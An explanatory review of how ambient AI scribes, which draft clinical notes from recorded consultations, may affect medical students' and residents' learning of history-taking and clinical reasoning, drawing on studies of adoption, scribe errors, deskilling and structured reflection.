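# Ambient AI scribes and how medical trainees learn clinical reasoning

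## What an ambient scribe does, and why trainees write notes

An ambient AI scribe is software that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a clinical note from it. The clinician reviews, corrects and signs the draft. Health systems buy scribes because notes take up so much of a doctor's day. Physicians write, read and store notes in software called the electronic health record (EHR). *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) reports that they spend about two hours in the EHR for every hour of direct patient care, and the work often runs into the evening.

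Medical students and newly graduated doctors also write notes. They learn to reason about patients partly by interviewing them and then writing down what they found and what they think it means. Software that drafts the note may take away some of this practice along with the paperwork. How much practice a trainee loses depends on what the note contains, how the scribe produces it and how far along the trainee is in training.

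### Stages of training, and who signs

Medical school in the United States usually lasts four years. Students spend the earlier part mostly in classrooms, where they also practice interviewing actors who play patients, and the later part in hospitals and clinics. Graduates are doctors but cannot yet work unsupervised. They enter residency, which is paid training in one specialty and takes three years in family medicine and about seven in neurosurgery. A first-year resident is called an intern, or PGY-1 (postgraduate year one). Senior residents, who are in their final years, run much of a ward's daily work and supervise interns and students. The word "trainee" covers both students and residents. The attending is the fully qualified physician who supervises the resident and is responsible for the patient's care.

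A supervising doctor has to check and sign a student's note. A resident signs her own notes, and the attending cosigns them and adds a statement of his own part in the care. Supervising physicians remain ultimately responsible for a note's accuracy when a scribe is used, according to the summary of an April 2026 discussion by the Organization of Program Director Associations, a US body for the people who run residency programs (OPDA, 2026). But a draft can make it unclear who has checked what, so *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (Shafazand, 2026) recommends that faculty cosign any trainee's note that began as an AI draft, with a stored record of the edits.

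Residents do a large share of all the documentation in most academic centers (Knych, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Scribes Join the Team*).

### The note and the reasoning behind it

Most notes follow the SOAP scheme: subjective, objective, assessment, plan. Suppose a 62-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, two weeks after a hip replacement. The subjective part records the history she reports, including when the breathlessness began, what makes it worse, which illnesses she has had and which drugs she takes. Doctors call the account of the current complaint the history of present illness. The objective part records what the clinician observes and measures, such as a fast pulse, a low oxygen level and a swollen left calf.

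In the assessment, the clinician states what she thinks is wrong and why. A good assessment opens with a problem representation, a sentence or two that turns the patient's story into a defined clinical problem, such as an older woman with sudden breathlessness and one swollen leg soon after surgery. The clinician leaves out nearly everything the patient said, and deciding what to omit takes judgment. Next is the differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Here a blood clot in the lung ranks first, followed by pneumonia and heart failure. In the plan, the clinician states what to do, in this case a scan and perhaps a blood thinner in the meantime. Doctors usually write these two parts together, as the "assessment and plan".

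As a working definition, clinical reasoning is the gathering and interpreting of patient information to reach a diagnosis and a plan. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, observed that the field has no generally accepted definition and that many articles on the subject never define the term. He described a cycle in which the physician combines what she knows with the first information about the patient to form a representation of the problem, uses it to decide what to ask or examine next, and revises it based on what she finds. She repeats the cycle until she is confident enough to settle on a diagnosis or to act. In the example, the recent surgery suggests a clot, so she looks at the legs, and the swollen calf strengthens her suspicion.

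On this description, much of the reasoning happens before anyone writes the note, so a scribe that only drafts the note leaves that part to the trainee. Gruppen also stressed that success with a problem in one area of medicine predicts little about success in another, because knowledge of the particular conditions matters more than any general method. Trainees therefore need practice with many kinds of patient, and writing a few notes carefully will not replace it.

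Teachers have firm views about what trainees gain from writing notes, but this has rarely been measured. Knych and colleagues argue that documenting a case teaches students to prioritize and synthesize information, and lets their teachers see their thinking. Some parts of a note do this more than others. Speakers at the program directors' meeting separated "core work" from "chore work" and listed the history of present illness, drug charts, and the structure of discharge summaries among the safer things to automate. They considered the assessment and plan the most dangerous to automate. Including the history among the safer tasks is debatable, because choosing which of a patient's remarks belong in it is part of the prioritizing that Knych and colleagues want students to practice.

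### From conversation to draft

*Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how one scribe works. Berta is open-source software, and Alberta Health Services in Canada runs a version of it in emergency departments. The clinician opens a session on a phone or computer and records the encounter, which in Alberta averaged 7.6 minutes.

A speech recognition model then turns the sound into text. Engineers score such models by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words in a transcript made by a person. Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*, tested three models on recordings of mock consultations. The model used in their own scribe, which they built for a US telehealth company, had the lowest error rate, at 26%. This fell to 21% when they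 gave the model a list of likely medical terms.

The scribe also has to assign each stretch of speech to the person who said it, a step called diarization. Mistakes here can be serious. If the patient's daughter says "I take warfarin" and the scribe attributes it to the patient, the note could wrongly list warfarin among the patient's medications. Ekstrom gives wrong attribution as one way a scribe could change the differential diagnosis without being noticed.

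Next, a large language model condenses the transcript into a structured draft. Berta's users choose a template, such as a full visit note or a handover, and 42% of the Alberta physicians customized at least one. The scribe that Morse and colleagues built makes separate requests to the model for the history of present illness, for past encounters and vital signs, and for the assessment and plan. It sends each result back to the model for verification, then joins the pieces. Half of the drafts arrived within about 14 seconds.

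Finally, the clinician reads the draft, edits it, moves it into the EHR and signs it. Berta requires the clinician to copy and paste the note. Other scribes are built into the EHR, and some process the conversation in real time, as *Beyond human ears* notes. At the telehealth company, the drafted histories were only about 4% longer than the versions clinicians filed, and the wording was similar. Such light editing could mean that the drafts were good, but it could also reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. A character count cannot distinguish between these explanations.

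Clinicians do have errors to check for. Of 141 British general practitioners who used scribes and answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% said errors occurred often or always, though most were minor. Problems arose mainly in consultations with several people in the room, complicated histories and encounters in languages other than English.

### What the recording leaves out

An ambient scribe works from a microphone, so it misses what isn't spoken. In an example from the program directors' meeting, a patient says "it hurts right here" and points to a spot below the ribs. The doctor sees exactly where the pain is, but the recording doesn't capture the location. The physical examination is mostly silent too. If the doctor feels an enlarged liver and doesn't mention it, the scribe has no access to the finding, so some clinicians speak their findings aloud. Morse and colleagues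 left the objective section out of their system so that clinicians write it themselves.

The larger omission is the doctor's unspoken reasoning. The doctor in the emergency department may rule out pneumonia because there is no fever or cough, and never say so. She may suspect cancer in another patient but not mention it until a test comes back. Morse and colleagues designed their assessment and plan section to summarize the clinician's impressions and treatment "as discussed with the patient", which is as much as a recording can support. Such a draft will omit whatever the doctor considered but didn't say, unless the language model fills the gap with something plausible. A trainee's reasons are especially likely to go unspoken at the bedside, because she often works them out afterwards with the attending or while writing.

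### Drafting is not diagnosing

A scribe in the narrow sense restates what people said, while diagnostic decision support proposes conditions that the clinician may not have considered. A third kind of software questions the patient, before or instead of the doctor. The distinction matters because each kind displaces different parts of the reasoning cycle. A trainee who uses only a scribe in the narrow sense still has to ask the questions and form a diagnosis.

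In practice, the line between summary and interpretation falls within the assessment and plan. Shafazand mentions that some ambient products offer clinical decision support and diagnostic reasoning. Even without such a feature, a summary can become interpretation. Knych and colleagues imagine a draft that reads "the ECG does not show a heart attack" when the actual reading was much less certain.

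Scribes and decision support also make different kinds of errors. A wrong diagnostic suggestion is a single claim that a doctor can reject. Ekstrom points out that a scribe's draft tends to leave things out or rearrange the story without flagging it, and that findings about decision support therefore apply only partly to scribes.

### How many hospitals and doctors use scribes

By June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals using the EHR from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted an ambient tool (62.6%), according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Teaching hospitals were no more or less likely to have adopted one after adjustment for other differences between hospitals. The count is generous because it includes hospitals whose parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one.

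Clinicians use ambient scribes for far fewer visits than they could. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that one academic health system gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to a scribe in January 2025, and by the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included it. A study of five US academic health systems counted 1,809 adopters, including residents, but only 577 used the scribe for half or more of their notes, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* gives this share as 32%, which counts 452 adopters whose frequency of use was unknown. Without them, the share is 43%.

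Surveys of individual doctors give lower numbers than the hospital count. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that in the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 28% said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% said they used it to assist with diagnosis. Doximity, which sells a scribe, found 29% of surveyed physicians using voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. In Britain, 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used a scribe in August 2025 and another 39% intended to. Present use is probably higher than any of these figures, because Epic has now released its own scribe (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*).

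The number of trainees who use scribes is harder to establish because access varies by residency program. As of April 2026, no specialty had national guidelines. The panelists at the program directors' meeting agreed that interns should wait to use scribes until they had shown they could write notes and reason without help.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were very or somewhat concerned about the loss of skills among today's students and residents. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes three things that "loss" can mean. Deskilling is losing an existing skill through reliance on automation. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because automation did the task during training. Mis-skilling is learning the machine's errors or biases as if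 they were correct practice.

A first-year medical student who uses an ambient scribe risks never learning to turn an interview into an assessment, or taking the scribe's drafts as her model of a good note and copying their faults. Deskilling hardly applies to her because she has almost no clinical reasoning to lose.

The new resident wrote notes as a student and can lose some of that skill, a possibility that Shafazand raises for people who have only just learned. But he has seen few patients, has rarely been responsible for a plan, and has yet to learn most of what residency should teach him, so never-skilling is the main concern for him too. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* likewise associates never-skilling with trainees and junior physicians, and deskilling with experienced ones.

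A senior resident can deskill in the ordinary sense, at least with conditions she has treated many times, but with a disease she has seen only twice she is closer to the student. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues more generally that a clinician's expertise is uneven because it develops through the cases they have encountered, which fits Gruppen's finding that reasoning depends on content. Mis-skilling is also possible wherever the resident cannot tell that a draft is wrong.

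To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same people without the tool before and after a period of using it. In never-skilling, trainees never had the skill to begin with, so researchers have to compare trainees who learned with a scribe to trainees who learned without one, testing both groups unaided on the same cases. Evidence of mis-skilling would be trainees repeating the software's particular errors in notes they write without it. Ekstrom, writing in October 2026, knew of no longitudinal study that compared the skills of trainees with different amounts of exposure to AI, and Shafazand had found no published study of how scribes affect medical students' early learning of documentation and reasoning.

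## What trainees learn by taking a history

Doctors begin to diagnose almost as soon as a patient names the problem. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) covers 119 primary care visits and reports where physicians got the hypothesis that proved correct. In 78% of the visits, it came from the chief complaint alone, which is the patient's stated reason for coming. In another 16%, it came from the rest of the history. The physical examination and urgent laboratory tests seldom produced the correct hypothesis, though they helped rule out wrong ones.

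Thinking of the right diagnosis is easier than settling on it. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites two earlier studies of how often physicians had the correct final diagnosis after taking the history. In one study, they had it for 82% of 80 outpatients, whose referral letters they had also read. In the other, they had it for only 41% of 243 patients with chest symptoms.

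### Choosing the next question

In *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015) imagine a physician meeting a young woman who clutches the left side of her head and says her headache started slowly. He thinks of migraine before asking anything. Migraine pain is typically severe and pulsating, and light makes it worse, so he asks about those features. If she says yes to each, he may assume without asking that sleep relieves the pain.

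Then he learns that she has a fever. Migraine wouldn't explain a fever, but a brain abscess (a pocket of infection) would. He now has two hypotheses and needs questions that help him tell them apart. Asking again how bad the pain is would tell him little, because both conditions can hurt badly. Asking about a recent ear or sinus infection is more useful, because such infections can spread to the brain and have no particular connection with migraine, so either answer would make one diagnosis more likely and the other less.

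A trainee who questions patients herself practices deciding what to find out. One mistake she can make is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to rule out the others. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* describes this as a common cause of diagnostic error. A student who reads a finished case gets little practice in avoiding it, because somebody else has already decided what to ask.

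Real interviews are less tidy than the headache example. The physicians in *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* always opened with standard questions about things like childhood illnesses and allergies, without a particular diagnosis in mind. One pediatrician said these questions gave her a direction. There is also an older dispute about whether doctors test hypotheses at all. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who argued in 1985 that when a diagnosis "pops" into a doctor's head within moments, it looks more like a matched pattern than a hypothesis. If McGuire was right, teaching students a general method of questioning won't help them much until they have patterns to match.

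### Illness scripts

Medical educators call these stored patterns illness scripts. A script links the conditions that make a disease likely, the fault in the body, and the symptoms and signs that result. For the woman with the hip replacement, the script links recent surgery to a clot blocking an artery in the lung, which causes sudden breathlessness and a fast pulse. Even a methodical doctor has no reason to ask about recent operations unless she knows this script. This helps explain why skill in one area of medicine carries over poorly to another.

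Teachers can't pass their illness scripts on to students. According to Lubarsky and colleagues, students start building their own in the classroom and refine them on patients, adding details from each case to the script they used to interpret it. The researchers recommend that beginners first see common diseases with typical presentations, so that they form a solid template, and that teachers point out rarer presentations to learners at every stage.

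*Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum* offers some evidence of this growth. Researchers asked people at different stages of training whether they could remember anyone with a given disease, then counted the answers that described a typical case. The count was 3 for first-year medical students, 12 for third-year students, 25 for second-year residents and 40 for faculty. Each stage had different people, and doctors also learn from reading and from colleagues, so the counts don't measure how much of the growth came from questioning patients.

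In *Learning clinical reasoning in the workplace*, Ruczynski, van de Pol and colleagues (2022) held focus groups with 18 Dutch students who had finished their first year of clinical rotations. The students recalled doing most of their reasoning after consultations at first, and more of it during consultations as the year went on. This is self-report from a small group, but if it holds generally, beginners work out much of the diagnosis after leaving the patient, when they would ordinarily be writing the note. A scribe's draft would reach them as they were starting that reasoning.

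### What experienced teachers look for

A supervisor has to infer a student's hypotheses from what she does with the patient. Haring, Cools and colleagues (2017), in *Observable phenomena that reveal medical students' clinical reasoning ability*, tried to identify the behaviors that reveal this reasoning. They recruited six physicians with leading teaching roles in internal medicine at a Dutch university hospital. Each watched recordings of two students interviewing new patients, twelve recordings in all, made in the last week of the students' internal medicine rotation. The physicians stopped the recording whenever they saw clear signs that a student was or wasn't reasoning, and explained aloud what they had noticed. The researchers then sorted these comments into themes.

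Most of the comments were about the student's own actions. The physicians wanted to see her take the lead, respond when the patient said something important, and establish a symptom's location and course. They listened for questions that implied a particular cause. When one student asked about stress, an assessor inferred that she was considering a stomach ulcer or reflux. He said of another student, "She is simply completing her list." The physicians also valued asking questions in a logical order and checking with the patient that both had understood. They valued summarizing aloud because what a student chose to include showed what she thought the problem was. A few comments were about body language, such as a despondent look.

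When a patient took over the interview or told the same story three times, the assessors took this as a sign that the student didn't know what to do with the information. They also noticed how much relevant information the student had gathered and how long it took.

The same behavior could count for or against a student. One student asked a patient in detail about a single day of dizziness when her main complaint was fatigue, and the assessor thought he had gone off track. The assessors mostly judged relevance by what they would have asked themselves, and sometimes could only say that they felt reasoning was happening. None of them heard the students explain their thinking, so a student who had memorized good questions might have impressed them. Haring and colleagues advise against judging reasoning by observation alone. Still, the indicators have proved usable. A rating scale by Fürstenberg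 and colleagues scores eight of them on five points each.

### What a scribe changes during the interview

A trainee using a scribe still chooses the questions and can do everything on the assessors' list, but she no longer has to take notes while the patient talks.

Taking notes could help a trainee learn, since she has to decide which facts are worth writing down. *Assessing clinical reasoning ability in fourth-year medical students* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) provides a little evidence. In Taiwan, 76 students in groups of four or five questioned an actor playing a patient, and each student then wrote down key facts and a most likely diagnosis. Those who got the diagnosis right had recorded 7.6 of 15 key facts on average, against 6.4 for the rest. However, the students had different cases. Students given a chest pain case recorded 7.7 facts on average and 88% got the diagnosis right,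 while those given an abdominal pain case recorded 4.6 and 8% got it right. An easy case could lead to both a fuller list and a correct answer, so the result doesn't show that writing facts down improves diagnosis.

A trainee may also make less effort to remember a patient's answers if software is recording them. Most scribes produce the draft only after the interview, so it can't replace her memory while she is asking questions. To notice that a fever doesn't fit with migraine, she has to remember the earlier answers when she hears about the fever. If she doesn't, she may end up with a complete draft without having asked the question that would have distinguished migraine from another diagnosis.

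A trainee who voices examination findings for the microphone could also summarize the history aloud. The patient could then correct her, and a supervisor in the room would hear what she considered important. She may hold back her more worrying hypotheses in front of the patient, though, so her summary may not reflect all of her reasoning.

The best measurements of what happens during consultations come from studying senior doctors. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) placed observers in outpatient clinics at Singapore General Hospital. Nine clinicians each worked one clinic session with the hospital's own scribe and one without it, seeing patients in 169 consultations in total. The share of the consultation that clinicians spent looking directly at the patient, as timed by the observers, rose from 69.6% without the scribe to 77.1%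 with it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between new and returning patients, the increase was 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.0). Eye contact increased for eight of the nine clinicians. Consultations did not become significantly shorter, and 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more.

The clinicians chose which session to use the scribe in, and both they and the observers knew when it was on, which may have affected the result. They were also practiced users with an average of nearly 21 years in medicine. Tan and colleagues did not measure learning or whether the doctors asked better questions. An experienced doctor who looks up from the screen may notice a wince and know what it means. A student might see the same wince and make nothing of it because she lacks the script to interpret it. But she has to see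 such signs to learn what they mean, so the extra attention to the patient could help her more in the long run than it helps the experienced doctor.

Other doctors have noticed less benefit. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, which also relied on observers in the room, found that neither patients nor doctors perceived better communication with a scribe. The summaries often missed non-verbal cues, and the notes contained more signs and plans but fewer symptoms. The software may have dropped the missing symptoms, or the doctors may never have asked about them. Only in the second case would the scribe have affected the questioning.

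### Software that questions the patient

Some hospitals have tested software that takes the history before the doctor arrives. A trainee who sees the patient next receives answers to questions she didn't choose, so she gets the practice described above only from the questions she asks afterwards.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients in one group spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, a chatbot on their phones. It then wrote a report containing the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes in the group without the chatbot, where the specialist got only the patient's age and sex. *Generative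 AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* cautions that the trial tested more than history collection, because the reports also proposed diagnoses and tests.

Tao and colleagues checked whether the specialists were just adopting the conclusions of the chatbot, PreA. They showed its report on the patient's phone so that doctors couldn't paste it into the record, and found that a classifier could barely distinguish notes written with PreA from notes written without it. They took this as compelling evidence against direct adoption, but notes can look alike whether the doctor or the chatbot did the reasoning. In a separate comparison, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in under 6%. In the rest, the specialist hadn't recorded a diagnosis. Where the two agreed, the specialist may have reached the diagnosis independently or read PreA's and accepted it.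 The trial did not test trainees' learning.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a teaching clinic in Boston typed answers to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Of the 77 clinicians who agreed to take part, 61 were residents, and 26 of the patients had appointments with residents. AMIE keeps a list of possible diagnoses and chooses its questions to fill the gaps, rather than following a fixed questionnaire. Trainees need the same exercise. AMIE's final list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases.

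For those visits, the research team sent the transcript and AMIE's list of diagnoses to the resident but not to the attending. An attending hearing the resident present the case might not know which ideas had come from the software. In interviews, the ten clinicians who saw the most patients in the study said that their visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. They compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, who usually gathers and summarizes this information.

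Checking a history also takes skill, but not the same skill as taking one. An experienced physician can notice that AMIE never asked about travel because her own script for a fever includes that question. A resident without that script may accept the history as complete. Physicians who monitored the chats warned about this kind of overreliance, and about clinicians fixing on the first diagnosis they read. The study by Brodeur and colleagues, which Google's parent company funded, had no comparison group and didn't measure what the residents learned.

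Clinics could adopt the software even if it does not outperform doctors. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot in which an automated rater scored how well AMIE, an AI system, and primary care physicians took histories from actors playing patients. In text-only consultations, AMIE scored 78.3% and the physicians 57.5%. With speech, the scores were nearly equal, at 78.3% and 77.5%. With video, AMIE scored 81.7% and the physicians 72.5%, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Much of the physicians' disadvantage in text seems to have come from having to type.

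Language models can also give trainees practice by playing the patient. *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students* describes a randomized trial in which ChatGPT played patients for students. For one group, it also assessed their questioning on Fürstenberg's eight criteria and suggested three improvements after each case. Students choose every question in this kind of exercise. Lubarsky and colleagues nevertheless consider the clinic the best place to develop scripts, and real patients are less predictable. In the Boston study, for example, two people had to withdraw during their chats with AMIE because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking.

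## What trainees learn by writing the note

After interviewing a patient, the trainee has to turn the patient's answers into an account of what is wrong. For *Documentation as composing*, Bowker, Torti and Goldszmidt (2022) spent more than 110 hours watching trainees do this on internal medicine teams at two hospitals in Ontario. They followed six medical students, seven first-year residents and eight senior residents, and asked them in short interviews what they were thinking.

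Trainees often began writing before they met the patient. Junior trainees copied past illnesses and drugs from old records, then used these notes to plan their questions. One first-year resident had written down seven of a patient's nine drugs when he stopped, wondered aloud why she was taking one of them, and opened another service's note to find out.

### From answers to an assessment

A trainee can't write down everything, so she has to choose what to include. The least experienced trainees in Ontario tried to avoid choosing by recording all the information they could find. Residents were more selective. One distrusted any medication list more than a month old, and another wrote down the important "negatives", which are symptoms the patient doesn't have. For example, the note on the woman with the hip replacement should include that she has no fever, because this counts against pneumonia,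 even though the patient would never have thought to mention it.

The trainee also has to put the information in order. Patients tell their story in the order they remember it, and old records list drugs in no useful order. One second-year resident recalled numbering each drug to match the disease it treated. A drug that matches no listed disease suggests an illness that nobody has recorded.

The trainee then translates the patient's words into clinical terms. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* (Deschênes, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 studies of this step, nearly all involving medical students. In its example, a 51-year-old woman has had difficulty breathing for 24 hours and stops for breath when she talks. Through a stethoscope, the clinician hears sounds like popping bubbles at the base of both lungs. The translation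 describes a middle-aged woman with dyspnea and bilateral crackles. Words such as "bilateral", "acute" and "proximal" are semantic qualifiers, abstract terms that usually have an opposite. Educators value them because doctors appear to organize their knowledge of diseases in these terms, so the translation helps a trainee connect the patient to an illness script.

Translation can also lose information. In the published example, "last 24 h" becomes "onset", and the reader no longer knows how long the woman has been ill. Heart failure can produce crackles in both lungs within a day, while scarring of the lungs can produce them over years, so knowing the duration helps distinguish the two.

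After choosing the terms, the trainee writes the problem representation and begins to rank and defend possible diagnoses. Bowker and colleagues describe a first-year resident who wrote a summary across the top of his assessment, listed "weakness" as the first problem, and paused because he didn't know the cause. The patient blamed a prescribed blood thinner. The resident didn't believe this was the cause, so he added two queries beside the word, looked through the laboratory results, and debated whether to order more blood tests.

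Trainees also noticed what they had failed to ask or examine when they wrote the note. One medical student documenting her findings realized she hadn't done a full neurological examination and would have to go back to the patient. Most of the junior trainees had moments like this. With a finished AI draft, trainees could miss such gaps because they no longer have to find something to put under each heading.

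Some trainees did little of this thinking and filled in every section of the note without trying to make sense of it as a whole. Trainees who had worked out little before presenting a case also got less teaching from it, because the senior resident tended to tell them what to think instead of discussing the case with them. One student just wrote down the senior's words.

The need to write things out faded with experience. A third-year resident said he had written full notes before dictating for every patient at the start of residency, for 20–30% of patients by the end of the first year, and for 1–2% by the third. He still wrote out his thinking for some complicated cases.

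### How teachers score the reasoning in a note

Some instruments for rating notes, such as QNOTE, cover the quality of documentation in general. The IDEA instrument concentrates on reasoning. Raters score the four elements in its name, which are interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning, and alternatives, on a three-point scale. The scale doesn't describe what earns each score, so raters can disagree. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, tried it on 15 notes at a New York medical center and got an intraclass correlation of 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement between raters. They then revised it as R-IDEA, which has explicit rules for awarding up to ten points. Agreement on 50 notes was 0.84.

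| Part of the assessment | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the chief complaint, the time course, and semantic qualifiers or unifying medical concepts |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | One point if the list or its ranking is only implied, or names a category such as "cardiac"; two if both the list and the ranking are explicit |
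| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 0–2 | One point for citing one objective finding, two for citing two or more |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | One point for citing one objective finding about at least one alternative, two for citing two or more |

Suppose a resident writes that a 62-year-old woman has acute breathlessness and one swollen leg two weeks after a hip replacement. That sentence should earn all four points for the summary. Ranking a clot in the lung above pneumonia earns two more, and citing the swollen calf and low oxygen level as evidence of a clot earns another two. If the resident's only remark about pneumonia is that the patient has no fever, the resident gets one point for alternatives, for a total of nine.

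Schaye and colleagues scored 252 admission notes by 30 residents and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty after residency), and 53% of the notes reached the six-point threshold for high quality. The trainees summarized well, averaging 3.37 out of 4. They averaged only 0.99 out of 2 for the differential diagnosis, 0.88 for explaining the lead diagnosis and 0.49 for explaining alternatives, so most notes included little about why the patient didn't have another condition.

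The raters saw only the assessment and plan, so they could judge whether the writer had shown reasoning but couldn't check that reasoning against the rest of the chart. A resident who argued well for the wrong diagnosis could therefore have scored ten.

A low score is ambiguous too. *Artificial intelligence based assessment of clinical reasoning documentation* used a machine learning model trained on R-IDEA ratings to classify 37,750 admission notes by 474 residents. It left out the interpretive summary, which was too complex for the model. The model rated 55% of the notes as high quality. The odds of a high-quality note fell by 7% with each additional note a resident wrote in a shift. Busy residents may have thought less carefully, or they may have thought just as carefully but written less down. Deschênes and colleagues concluded that asking students to think aloud gives better access to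 their reasoning than reading their notes, particularly when the notes are sparse.

### Does writing improve the reasoning?

Researchers could test whether writing notes improves diagnosis by comparing trainees who write notes with trainees who don't, which is also how they would test for never-skilling. Bowker and colleagues knew of no earlier study of the role of documentation in trainees' learning, and they didn't test anyone themselves.

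Trainees do believe that writing helps. The senior residents in Ontario said they couldn't have reached their level of skill without first learning to work through cases in writing. *Training in the Era of EHR*, by Tsai, Bellantoni and colleagues, reports a survey in which medical students at a large US medical center said writing notes had improved their clinical reasoning. However, people who learned one way can't easily tell how they would have done with another.

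One small experiment seems to directly test the effect of writing a note. In *Medical documentation as a reflection tool to help learners reduce clinical errors* (Kempner, 2022), 16 senior medical students answered a simulated page from a nurse about a patient with urgent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure. Each student asked for more history by phone, discussed a plan, and then wrote a brief note. On a weighted checklist of correct actions, the students scored 75% for the phone call alone and 86% for the call and note combined (p = 0.00097). They were more likely to include critical steps, such as giving magnesium and treating the blood pressure, once they had written the note.

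The combined score couldn't be lower than the phone score, because the note could add items but not remove any. Kempner also had no comparison group that got the same extra time to think without writing, and she didn't retest the students later. Still, the result shows that students thought of useful steps after hanging up, which a scribe recording the call would probably have missed.

Better evidence comes from experiments on a written exercise called structured reflection. The student reads a case and writes down a first diagnosis. She then fills in a table, listing the findings that support the diagnosis, those that count against it, and those she would expect but doesn't see. She does the same for alternative diagnoses, then ranks all the diagnoses. The table covers much the same content as the last three parts of R-IDEA.

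*Reflection as a strategy to foster medical students' acquisition of diagnostic competence* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2012) compared this exercise, structured reflection, with giving an immediate diagnosis and with listing a differential diagnosis. The study's 46 fourth-year students practiced on six cases and then diagnosed new cases of the same diseases. On a test straight after practice, structured reflection had the lowest average accuracy, 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for listing a differential. A week later the order had reversed, with 0.66 for reflection and 0.48 for the differential.

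The same group repeated the comparison with 110 students in *How can students' diagnostic competence benefit most from practice with clinical cases?* (2014). A week after practice, students who had used structured reflection scored 0.67 on new cases of the diseases they had practiced. Those who had listed a differential scored 0.51, and those who had given a single diagnosis scored 0.36. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The reflection group also did better on related diseases that hadn't appeared in practice, scoring 0.44 compared with about 0.33 for the others.

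If these results carry over to real notes, a trainee gains little from listing possible diagnoses and more from setting out the evidence for and against each one. The residents and fellows in New York seldom did this for the alternative diagnoses.

Trainees may not have to write the text themselves to benefit. People often remember material better when they produce it than when they read it (the generation effect), but *Fostering novice students' diagnostic ability* (Mamede, Figueiredo-Soares and colleagues, 2019) found no clear advantage for writing an analysis over reading a good one. The 80 third-year students either filled in the table unaided, filled it in after being given the alternative diagnoses, or studied a table that an expert had completed. Two weeks later, the groups scored 0.41, 0.58 and 0.54 respectively on the diseases they had studied. Only the difference between the first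 two groups was statistically significant, and studying the completed table took less effort. Among more advanced students, *Effects of free, cued and modelled reflection on medical students' diagnostic competence* (Ibiapina, Mamede and colleagues, 2014) found that studying correct examples taught more than unguided reflection. These examples were expert arguments for and against each diagnosis, which a scribe's draft of a conversation will rarely contain.

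Trainees can learn some of the same things by speaking. In self-explanation, a student tells herself why a disease would cause each symptom in a case. *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning* (Chamberland, Mamede and colleagues, 2020) summarizes experiments in which students who did this diagnosed less familiar problems better a week later. At Chamberland's medical school in Quebec, students explain each case aloud into a recorder before they fill in a reflection table. On the wards, trainees also reason aloud when they present a new patient to a senior doctor. *What physicians reason about during admission case review* (Juma and Goldszmidt, 2016) analyzes recordings of these discussions for 19 patients and reports an average of about 18 distinct reasoning tasks per review, such as judging how severe the illness was or weighing treatments.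 The senior doctor changed or added to the team's reasoning about the most likely diagnosis for 12 of the 19 patients. A trainee who stopped writing notes would still get this practice, though she might be less prepared for it.

Not every experiment has found that reflection helps. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) found no benefit among 186 students. However, they measured accuracy on the cases the students were reflecting on, and in the 2012 experiment the advantage appeared only a week later. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022) taught the procedure to first-year residents in general practice, who studied worked examples and explained the method on video. One to three weeks later, the training had not carried over to new cases, a result that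 is harder to reconcile with a general benefit from reflection.

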